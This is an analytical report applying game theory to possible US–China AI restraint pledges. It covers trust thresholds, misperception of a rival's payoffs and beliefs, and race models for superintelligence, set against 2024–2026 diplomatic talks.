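# Misjudging a rival's payoffs in US–China AI commitments

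## Which games describe an AI pledge between Washington and Beijing?

The United States and China have the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) industries, and since 2024 their governments have held occasional talks about the risks. So far they have promised to keep talking, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans in control of certain decisions, but they have not agreed to any limit on what their developers may build. Critics of such limits usually argue that the other side would cheat, and sometimes they are right. Two governments that would both prefer to keep a pledge can also both break it, if each expects the other to break it and dislikes being the only one that holds back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how this happens and how it differs from cheating that a government intended all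 along.

Suppose the two governments agree that no developer in either country will carry out a training run above an agreed size without outside safety tests. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Outside tests are checks for dangerous abilities or behaviour by people who do not work for the developer. No such pledge exists, but it is concrete enough to reason about. Each government can cooperate, which means keeping the pledge and making its companies and armed forces keep it, or defect, which means breaking it openly or secretly. Two choices on each side make four outcomes, and each government has a payoff for each of them:

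- R, the "reward", when both cooperate
- T, the "temptation", when it alone defects
- P, the "punishment", when both defect
- S, the "sucker's payoff", when it alone cooperates

A payoff is how much a state values an outcome relative to the other possible outcomes, counting everything the state cares about. For an AI pledge, that includes military strength, commercial gain, the danger from a badly tested model, trouble at home, and how the government feels about its rival's position. Payoffs describe what a government wants, whether or not outsiders think it should.

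A government's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, with the other government's choice held fixed. When each government's choice is a best response to the other's, the pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short. An equilibrium can be bad for both governments, because it requires only that neither can raise its own payoff by changing its choice alone.

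### Assurance game, prisoner's dilemma and deadlock

Three games cover most of the argument about AI pledges. They differ in how a government ranks the four outcomes. The tables show illustrative payoffs, with the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

In an assurance game, which political scientists also call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, R > T ≥ P > S.

| Assurance game | China cooperates | China defects |
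|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Beijing keeps the pledge, Washington gets 4 by keeping it and 3 by cheating, so it does better to keep the pledge. If Beijing cheats, Washington gets 0 by keeping the pledge and 2 by cheating, so it does better to cheat. The same reasoning holds for Beijing. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, and both governments prefer the first. A government might rank the outcomes this way if it feared an untested giant model of its own almost as much as a foreign one, or if it thought that a secret lead would be short and the collapse of the agreement damaging. Which equilibrium the two reach depends on what each expects of the other. The trust threshold is the lowest probability of the rival cooperating at which a government does at least as well by cooperating as by cheating. It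 varies with the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.

In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. The two best outcomes have changed places.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China cooperates | China defects |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US defects** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Cheating now brings Washington 4 instead of 3 if Beijing keeps the pledge, and 2 instead of 0 if Beijing cheats. The same holds for Beijing, so mutual cheating is the only equilibrium, even though both governments would do better if both kept the pledge. Trust does not help, because a government that is sure its rival will keep the pledge still gains by cheating. Enforcement might help. Suppose inspectors would catch a lone cheater half the time, the penalty would lower the cheater's payoff by 4, and neither government would punish the other if both cheated. The expected payoff from cheating alone would then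 fall from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game.

In deadlock, T > P > R > S.

| Deadlock | China cooperates | China defects |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **US defects** | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

A government with these preferences would rather race than hold back alongside its rival. It may expect to win, think the tests are worthless, or see slow progress as the greater danger. Both sides defect and neither regrets it. Inspections would not make the pledge work, because both governments prefer the 3 from racing to the 2 from restraint and so have no reason to let inspectors in.

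The two governments may rank the outcomes differently. An assurance type is a state that would keep a pledge if the other side did, while an exploiter type would break it even then, as in the prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. One exploiter type is enough to ruin the pledge, because it cheats whatever the other government does, and the other government's best response is then to cheat as well. Analysts disagree about which of these games AI development resembles.

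### What defecting would look like, and how a government could misread it

A state or developer could break the example pledge in several ways, some much easier to notice from abroad than others. A state could train a large model in an undeclared data centre, or divide the work so that each part appears to stay below the agreed size. It could also use computers in a third country. Chinese companies can rent computing power in overseas data centres, a route that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A developer could skip the tests, or give the testers a weaker model than the one it uses. A government could exempt its armed forces, on the ground that outsiders may not examine secret systems, and let them use an untested model. Or it could comply itself but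 help firms evade the pledge, for instance by supplying chips or warning them of an inspection.

A firm can also break the rules against its government's wishes, and a foreign government may find this hard to tell apart from state cheating. Confusing the two is a mistake about actions, which is different from a mistake about capabilities or preferences. If a large new data centre opened in western China, for example, American analysts might misjudge capabilities by thinking that its chips could carry out a run above the agreed size when they could not. They might misjudge actions by concluding that Beijing had ordered such a run when it had not. Or they might get both of those right and misjudge preferences, by wrongly believing that Beijing would order a secret run even if it were certain that American companies were keeping the pledge. Chinese analysts could make the same mistakes about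 a site in Texas.

Satellites and inspectors can correct many mistakes about a rival's capabilities and actions. Mistakes about its preferences are harder to correct, because an assurance type also defects when it expects the other side to defect. If inspectors found a secret Chinese training run, the discovery would be equally consistent with an exploiter type that wanted the lead and an assurance type that believed the Americans were already cheating.

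The mistakes can also occur together. An official who overestimates how far ahead one secret run would put China will probably overestimate T for Beijing too, and may then mistake an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma.

### Talks and commitments, 2024 to 2026

The two governments' actual agreements are much weaker than the example pledge. They held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed the previous November. The delegations issued no joint statement. American officials said afterwards they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. No second round followed before Biden left office.

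Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included this in its written account of the meeting. Neither had announced any plan to hand that decision to a machine, so they gave up little by making the statement.

The subject returned in 2026 under President Donald Trump. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with helping to move AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists saw only an uncertain promise in the newly announced channels for consultation. In July, Asia Times (2026), citing Reuters, reported plans for the first official AI dialogue of the Trump presidency. It added that Chinese state media and commentators attributed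 US interest to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

US and Chinese officials discussed AI during economic and trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, according to Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). In those meetings, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The summit then produced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and an agreement to set up the channel.

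ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match almost word for word but differ in the name and timing of the talks. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would occur "by" November 2026, while the Chinese State Council wrote of an "AI Dialogue" whose next exchange would occur "in" November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, although researchers usually reserve it for systems far beyond human ability. The governments also gave different accounts of what they had agreed to call the subject. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the American term, as Berkowitz reported. On the same day, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording, and continued to speak of AI, according to 羊城派's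 *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026).

The larger gaps were practical. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would have to give the other. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but the Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

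Bessent described the American aims more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. The dialogue was supposed to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and Bessent expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest real parallel to the example pledge, but it falls well short, because exchanging methods does not oblige anyone to run a test and a test before release comes after training has ended. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue carried no commitment to slow AI development. Trump had agreed to the alert channel in September but, citing American leadership, voiced reluctance to add new guardrails. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China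 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", AsiaOne reported. In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, as a bar on autonomous AI in "major military actions". The first version would cover supply software and the targeting of a single drone, while the second would exclude most such uses.

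The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is one leader's proposal, and it doesn't specify any decision that a human must make. The only joint agreement Xinhua reported was to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". A fuller Chinese-language readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), includes a call by Trump for closer cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence" that the English version omits.

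Beijing may think that "human control" already covers military use. It may have accepted the point in conversation without wanting to publish it. Or each leader may have made a similar remark, and Bessent called this an agreement. The public accounts do not show which explanation is correct. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The 2024 nuclear statement is more certain because both governments wrote it down.

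None of these commitments legally binds either government. They rest on parallel statements and on Bessent's remarks, with no published provision for inspections or penalties. An exploiter type could easily join a dialogue, open a hotline and endorse human control without giving up any training runs, and an assurance type would do the same, so an outsider can learn little from these commitments about which game the two governments are playing. The incident channel could still be useful because it would let one government explain an accident before the other took it for an attack. That helps with mistakes about actions, but much less with beliefs about preferences.

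It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation, or a meeting of officials around it, as the promised exchange. Neither Xinhua's readout nor AsiaOne's account of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session, though officials could have met without publicity.

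The summit also left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In the CNBC interview, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and said that competition would not affect the military understanding. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

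## How does a wrong belief about the rival make both sides defect?

An assurance type keeps a pledge only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to keep it too. The payoffs determine how likely that has to be. Suppose Washington is an assurance type and expects Beijing to cooperate with probability p. By cooperating, Washington gets R with probability p and S with probability 1 − p. By defecting, it gets T with probability p and P with probability 1 − p. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

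pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P

which rearranges to

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

R − T is what Washington would lose by cheating a partner that kept the pledge. P − S is what it would lose by keeping the pledge while Beijing cheated. Solving for p gives the trust threshold:

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The formula applies to two governments that each choose once, at the same time, and want the highest average payoff.

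A pledge with R = 2, T = 1, P = 0 and S = −1 has a threshold of 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If a second pledge has the same payoffs except that cooperating alone is much worse, with S = −4, the threshold rises to 4/(1 + 4), or 0.8. A government that put the chance that its rival would cooperate at 0.7 would keep the first pledge and break the second, even though it values mutual restraint equally in both. A pledge to share test methods might resemble the first, because a government would lose relatively little if its rival shared nothing back. A cap on training runs might resemble the second, at least for a government that feared it could never recover the ground it lost by holding back alone.

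Robert Jervis thought that this fear of being the only one to cooperate was the main thing driving states into conflicts they did not want. His *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives the American debate over the hydrogen bomb as an example. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". The two camps could have agreed on what Moscow was likely to do and still recommended different policies, because they disagreed about S, the payoff from cooperating alone.

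A government can also leave R out of the calculation. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He did not consider the case in which neither built.

### Where the rival's payoffs come in

Washington has to estimate p, partly from what it believes about Beijing's payoffs. An exploiter type never cooperates, so p cannot be higher than the probability that Beijing is an assurance type.

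Suppose that both governments are assurance types, but each gives the other only a 0.4 chance of being one. Suppose also that a government loses only 1 if it keeps the pledge while the other breaks it. Even if every assurance type cooperated, each government would expect an average of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2 from keeping the pledge and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 from breaking it. Both therefore defect and get 0, when each could have had 2, although neither made an arithmetic error or wanted to exploit the other.

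A government can also identify its rival's type correctly and still misjudge the size of the rival's payoffs. Suppose Washington knows that Beijing is an assurance type and that Beijing puts the chance of American cooperation at 0.7. Beijing's threshold is 0.5, so it will cooperate. But Washington believes that cheating alone would be worth 1.8 to Beijing, when the true figure is 1. Washington therefore calculates Beijing's threshold as 1/(0.2 + 1), or 0.83, and expects Beijing to cheat, so it cheats.

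Such an overestimate may start as a mistake about capabilities and become a mistake about preferences. Levy (1983) pointed out in *Misperception and the Causes of War* that the two are hard to separate in a payoff table, because how much a state wants a war depends partly on its chance of winning.

### Beliefs about the other side's beliefs

Washington may defect even if it trusts Beijing's preferences, because an assurance type may itself defect out of distrust. Suppose Washington is 90 per cent sure that Beijing is an assurance type, but thinks Beijing sees only a 30 per cent chance that Washington is one. If Beijing did believe this, it would defect whichever type it was, because 0.3 is below the threshold of 0.5. Washington therefore puts p at 0, not 0.9, and defects to avoid getting −1.

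Washington's error here concerns a second-order belief, meaning what one side believes about the other side's beliefs. If Beijing trusts Washington and keeps the pledge, Washington has cheated a willing partner. If Beijing makes the same error about Washington, both cheat, although each is 90 per cent sure that the other would rather cooperate. Washington needs evidence that Beijing trusts it, since more evidence of Beijing's good intentions would not change its decision.

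The economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky (2023) showed in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* that distrust on one side can be enough to prevent mutual cooperation, even when neither side is wrong about the other's beliefs. Each of the two players in their game is either "normal", with the preferences of an assurance type, or "bad", and always defects. Each player knows its own type, and both know how likely each thinks the other is to be bad. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if neither puts that likelihood above a cutoff, which equals 1 minus the trust threshold. The cutoff is 0.5 for the cheap pledge and 0.2 for the costly one.

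Suppose Washington is certain that Beijing is normal, but Beijing thinks Washington is probably bad. Beijing will defect out of fear. Washington knows it will, so it defects too. Mutual defection would remain an equilibrium even if both sides fully trusted each other.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky add that the result is the same whether or not the feared probability is accurate. A government that correctly gives its rival a 60 per cent chance of being bad will behave just like one that got the same figure from prejudice or poor intelligence. An outsider who sees only that both governments defect can't tell which of them, if either, was mistaken.

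### How the mistake confirms itself

Watching a rival should correct a government's mistaken beliefs over time, but whether it does depends on how the government interprets what it sees.

Suppose Washington begins with a 0.6 probability that Beijing is an assurance type, and then learns that China is rapidly building up computing power for military AI. An exploiter type would do this with probability 0.95. An assurance type would do it with probability 0.8, because it is afraid of what the Americans are building. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a new probability of

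(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.48 / 0.86 ≈ 0.56.

Washington's trust has barely changed, because either type of rival would probably have built up. It is still above 0.5, so Washington can still keep the low-stakes pledge if it expects an assurance type to do the same.

A second observer in Washington starts from the same 0.6 but forgets that fear also causes build-ups. This observer thinks that an assurance type would have had little reason to act this way, and puts the probability at 0.2 instead of 0.8. The new figure is

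(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.12 / 0.50 = 0.24.

The pledge is no longer achievable. If both observers treat another build-up of the same kind as fresh evidence, the careful observer's trust falls to about 0.52 and the other's to 0.06. A third build-up would take even the careful observer just below 0.5, so in this case good reasoning delays the loss of trust but doesn't prevent it.

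Jervis described how officials come to make the second observer's mistake. They know that their own weapons are for defence and assume that the other side knows this too. If the other side arms or objects, they rule out fear and conclude that it has aggressive plans. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO, at which Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had reason to fear the treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and quoted the Bible on the guilty who flee when nobody is chasing them. Anyone who reasoned like this would count a Soviet protest as evidence of Soviet guilt, without considering that an innocent Soviet government might also have feared the treaty.

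An observer can also attribute too much of a rival's build-up to fear. If it thought an assurance type was just as likely to build up as an exploiter type, it would learn nothing from any build-up and could go on trusting a rival that meant to cheat, as Jervis thought the British had done with Hitler.

The wrong belief appears to confirm itself when the doubtful government acts on it. If Washington loses trust and breaks the pledge or speeds up its own programme, Beijing, which really is an assurance type, does the same in reply. Beijing has then defected as Washington predicted, but Washington's belief that Beijing would defect even if the United States cooperated remains untested, because the United States did not cooperate. Levy warned historians about the same trap, since an arms build-up may be the result of an exaggerated fear or a sign that the fear was justified. To tell which, an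 analyst must date the belief and ask whether it was accurate then, before anyone had acted on it.

### When a wrong belief changes nothing

Many mistakes about a rival's preferences do no damage. In *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), the political scientist Arthur Stein expanded an argument he first published in 1982 about when such mistakes matter. He assumed that each state chooses between cooperating and defecting, knows its own preferences, and tries to get the most for itself. If one choice is best for a state whatever its rival does, it has a dominant strategy. Misreading the rival can then lead to an unpleasant surprise, but it cannot change the state's choice.

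His example is the 1940–41 crisis between the United States and Japan. Following the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, he treats it as deadlock, a situation in which both governments preferred war to a compromise. Either government may have expected the other to back down, and both may have been surprised when war broke out. But they would have stood firm even if they had known each other's preferences perfectly, so their surprise is not evidence that misperception caused the war.

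In the example AI pledge, if Washington is an exploiter type, it would cheat whatever it believed about Beijing, so a wrong belief can't be the cause. Misperception prevents mutual cooperation only if both governments are assurance types and at least one misjudges the other's preferences or beliefs. Anyone who blames the failure of an AI agreement on misunderstanding therefore needs evidence about both governments' preferences.

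Stein found two situations in which one side's error could cause mutual defection that accurate knowledge would have prevented. In the first, both sides are assurance types, or "reciprocators", which answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, but one wrongly believes that the other will always defect. In the second, an "opportunist", which cheats a cooperative rival but backs down before a firm one, tries to take advantage of a rival that it wrongly expects to give way. Stein thought Germany might have been an opportunist when it misread Britain in July 1914. Underestimating a rival's willingness to fight can therefore lead to conflict, as can overestimating its hostility. Misreading can also help, because a reciprocator that wrongly thinks another reciprocator will cooperate no matter what has a good reason to cooperate itself.

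Stein then examined nine games that Snyder and Diesing had found in historical crises, and concluded that misperception would not by itself turn a crisis between adversaries into an avoidable war. But none of the nine is an assurance game, so this conclusion does not cover two assurance types that distrust each other. Levy objected more broadly that, although Stein had shown that misperception matters only under a narrow set of theoretical conditions, Stein had not counted how often those conditions occur, and they might be common.

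Stein's result is also limited because it takes the available choices as given, and governments can change them. Suppose the AI pledge is a prisoner's dilemma that inspections and penalties would turn into an assurance game. Without inspections, Washington will cheat whatever it thinks of Beijing, so a wrong belief doesn't affect whether it keeps the pledge as written. But if Washington wrongly believes that Beijing is in deadlock and would reject any inspector, it may never propose inspections that both would have accepted.

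### How a small chance of an exploiter type can spread

In the cases so far, a non-binding pledge failed only when there was a good deal of distrust. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström found conditions under which it can fail with almost none. They were formalising a story by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

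Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, modelled two states that decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, each gets 0. A state that holds back while the other builds loses d. Building costs c, and a state that builds alone also gains a small advantage m. In this report's notation, R = 0, T = m − c, P = −c and S = −d. A state whose cost is less than m is an exploiter type and will build regardless of what the other does. All others are assurance types, because d is larger than any possible cost. Each state knows its own cost but only the probability distribution of the other's, and the two costs are independent.

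Suppose, for illustration, that d is 10, m is 0.08, and each state's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Only 1 per cent of possible states are then exploiter types. But a state that faces a 1 per cent chance of being left behind loses 0.1 on average by holding back, so an assurance type with a cost below about 0.18 will build as well. That raises the chance that a state builds to 2.2 per cent, which leads states with costs up to 0.30 to build and raises the chance to 3.8 per cent. It reaches 11 per cent by the fifth step and 40 per cent by the tenth. At the fourteenth step every state builds, even those with the highest costs. Each state can work through all these steps before it chooses, so the fear takes no time to spread.

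Both states in this example correctly believe that the other is 99 per cent likely to be an assurance type. They still end up in an arms race because neither knows the other's exact cost and each knows that the other is just as uncertain. So if two governments that both prefer restraint fail to agree, neither has necessarily misjudged the other.

The result depends heavily on how the costs are distributed. Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition requires that, for every cost c, the probability that a state's cost is at or below c, multiplied by d, is at least c. An even spread of costs satisfies it. If 1 per cent of possible states were exploiter types and all the rest had costs between 6 and 8, the fear would not spread, because even a state with a cost of 6 would build only if it thought the other was about 60 per cent likely to build. Restraint and mutual building would then both be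 equilibria. The fear also does not spread if both sides know one state's exact cost. The political scientist Andrew Kydd had used only two types, "greedy" states and "security seekers", and in his model a few greedy states give the others no reason to arm.

It is unclear which version fits AI better. Outsiders have only a rough idea of what racing would cost either government, which favours a wide spread. But the costs are probably not independent, since a serious AI accident in one country could harm the other. Baliga and Sjöström, citing work by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, suggest that their result would still hold if the costs had a shared element, as long as enough difference between the states remained.

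Baliga and Sjöström also found that talk could greatly reduce the chance of an arms race, even when promises were free to make and nobody enforced them. This is surprising, because every type of state wants its rival to hold back and so seems to have the same reason to sound peaceful. In their model's solution, assurance types with low costs of building sound hawkish, and everyone else sounds dovish, sincerely or not. The hawkish states care most about matching what the other side does, and their message makes that easier to predict. Two states that sound hawkish both hold back, while a hawkish state and a dovish one both build. Because the hawkish states have identified themselves, a sincere dove can trust another state that sounds dovish. If exploiter types are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero. However, an exploiter type sometimes poses as a dove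 and builds alone, and Baliga and Sjöström show that free talk cannot prevent an arms race without this risk.

### Misread actions and repeated dealings

A real AI pledge would last for years, and each government would judge the other by actions it could see only imperfectly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three problems. Mistrust is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities, misperception is seeing its actions inaccurately, and misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has seen or how much it trusts you. Misjudging a rival's payoffs counts as mistrust in their terms, although many other writers call it misperception.

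The two countries' dispute over Taiwan is a recent case of misunderstanding. At a security conference in Singapore in 2022, the American and Chinese defence ministers each said that their own side had left the status quo alone and that the other side, or its friends, was changing it. When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi later visited the island, most Americans thought the trip fit existing policy, while China saw it as a significant escalation. If each side thinks it has done nothing new, it will look to the other's motives to explain the other's reaction.

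To see how the three problems combine, suppose the governments take turns to move first, and the second mover sees a report of the first mover's action before choosing. The report sometimes shows a cooperative act as a hostile one, but never the reverse. Moving in turn makes it easier to begin cooperating. If the second mover will answer defection with defection, the first mover gains nothing by cheating, so T drops out of its calculation. With the payoffs of the cheap pledge and a 5 per cent chance of misreading, the first mover needs trust of only about 0.35, instead of 0.5, to cooperate.

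Suppose both governments are assurance types that begin with 0.8 trust in each other. Washington moves first and cooperates, but Beijing misreads this as defection. Misreadings happen only 5 per cent of the time, so Beijing takes the report seriously. Its trust falls to (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2), or about 0.17, and it defects. (If misreadings happened 20 per cent of the time, its trust would fall only to 0.44.) In the next round Beijing moves first and defects again. Washington does not know about the original misreading. It considers that Beijing might have misread it in the first round, or that it might be misreading Beijing now, but these explanations are too unlikely to keep its trust above the 0.35 it needs to cooperate. Its trust falls to about 0.28, and it defects too. From then on both governments defect in every round.

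The first mistake does lasting damage because Washington doesn't know that Beijing made it. If Washington had known that Beijing had misread its move, it would have understood why Beijing defected and kept cooperating. Beijing would eventually have seen a cooperative move correctly, and one would have been enough to show that Washington was not a bad player, since a bad player never cooperates. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal players whose misreadings are public always reach lasting cooperation eventually, provided that their initial trust is high enough for the first mover to cooperate. The planned incident channel might help if each government used it to tell the other what it thought it had seen, but a government that suspected cheating might prefer to keep its evidence secret to protect the source.

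The pattern changes again if each government remembers only what it saw the last time the other moved first. After several rounds, hostility is only weak evidence about the rival, because a misreading in any of those rounds could have started the quarrel. Eventually it becomes worth trying to cooperate again. With the numbers used here, the first mover would try every third round, whatever it had last seen, and cooperation would last until the next misreading.

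Conflict persists in this version of the model even when misreadings become rarer. Conflicts start less often, but each lasts longer, because a hostile report is more convincing when mistakes are rare. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this result to dispute Kydd's conclusion that needless conflicts between security seekers should be a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Their objection depends on the model's short memory, which they interpret as successive generations that know the current state of relations but not how it came about. Governments with archives and intelligence services remember more, though a new administration may give its predecessor's files little weight.

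All three versions also assume that a player's type never changes, that neither side sees how the other responds when it moves second, and that each cares only about the current round. The last assumption makes cooperation harder, because a government that valued the future might risk cooperating once just to learn what its rival would do, as in Kydd's two-round model.

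## Is US–China AI restraint really an assurance game?

Misperception can wreck an AI pledge only if both countries are assurance types, so the argument about misperception needs some reason to think that at least one US–China pledge is an assurance game.

Most of the formal work on this concerns the most powerful systems anyone hopes to build. It deals with either artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military work, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), in the researchers' stricter sense of the term.

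Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked an early version of this question about companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They drew up a two-by-two game without filling in the payoffs, and listed five things that would make a developer more likely to cooperate on safety: more trust that the other would cooperate, a higher payoff when both cooperate (R), a higher payoff for cooperating alone (S), a lower payoff for defecting alone (T) and a lower payoff when both defect (P). They did not claim to know which game AI development was, but they thought developers might overestimate how much their interests clashed. Later writers have tried to fill in the payoffs for states.

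### The argument that superintelligence is a trust dilemma

Supporters of an American race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, large enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and argue that they make a race dangerous. China would have reason to attack or sabotage an American project before it was finished. The Americans might lose control of a system stronger than any army. Even if they kept control, a handful of people would hold power that no court or legislature could check. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer that nobody built ASI, and would build it only if it expected the other to.

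They illustrate this with the following payoffs, shown here with the American payoff first:

| Trust dilemma | China cooperates | China defects |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their own table has the two payoffs in each one-sided outcome the other way round. Read in the usual order, it would make cooperating the best choice whatever the other side did, which is not the game they describe.)

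The trust threshold here is only 1/(8 + 1), or 0.11. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

However, the numbers in the table only illustrate an order of preference, and another example in the same paper gives a very different threshold. Suppose the United States is about to build ASI and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI if the United States does not, and it considers that outcome just as bad as losing control. If it cares only about survival, it will build, because that is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent, so its trust threshold is 0.9. For a state in this position, the threshold is 1 minus the risk it sees in its own project. For the threshold to be 0.11, as in the table,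 Washington would have to believe that its own project had an 89 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

Both examples are assurance games because in each the United States prefers that nobody build ASI. But the second would require almost perfect inspections.

The dangers of war and of unchecked power at home add to the risk of building, though it is hard to know by how much. China can only attack a project it knows about. Katzke and Futerman think the huge data centres would be impossible to hide, but they accept that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with far less computing power. Their argument about unchecked power mainly concerns liberal democracy. China's leaders might fear a new centre of power inside their own system, but the loss of checks and balances would not worry them in the same way. In either country, some of the people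 deciding whether to build might expect to be in control afterwards.

### How bad losing control would have to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be before two self-interested states preferred to pause. One state, the Frontrunner, may be ahead of the other, the Laggard. Four quantities determine what they do:

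- the capability gap, which is how far ahead the Frontrunner is
- the winner's advantage W, which runs from 0, when coming second is as good as coming first, to 1, when the winner takes everything
- the cost of uncontrolled ASI, C, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1
- technological uncertainty, σ, which is high when nobody knows what it takes to build ASI and a lead therefore counts for less

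Each state either races or pauses. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that its system causes a catastrophe for both countries. A state that pauses and still wins causes no catastrophe. If both pause, one of them still eventually builds ASI safely, and each has an even chance of winning if they are evenly matched.

Suppose that the states are evenly matched, that the winner takes everything, and that σ is 0.1. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The formulas then give these payoffs for different values of C:

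| C | R | T | P | S | Game | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 | Assurance game | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Assurance game | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.50 | −0.04 | −0.48 | −0.55 | Assurance game | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony | 0 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma until C reaches about 1.6. Just above that, each state would keep the pledge only if it were nearly certain that the other would too. At about 8.9 the game becomes harmony, in which cooperating is best whatever the other side does.

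The two boundaries come from two formulas. Let s be 0.85, the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, let B be (1 − s)/σ, and let L be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

and it will pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (sW / (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

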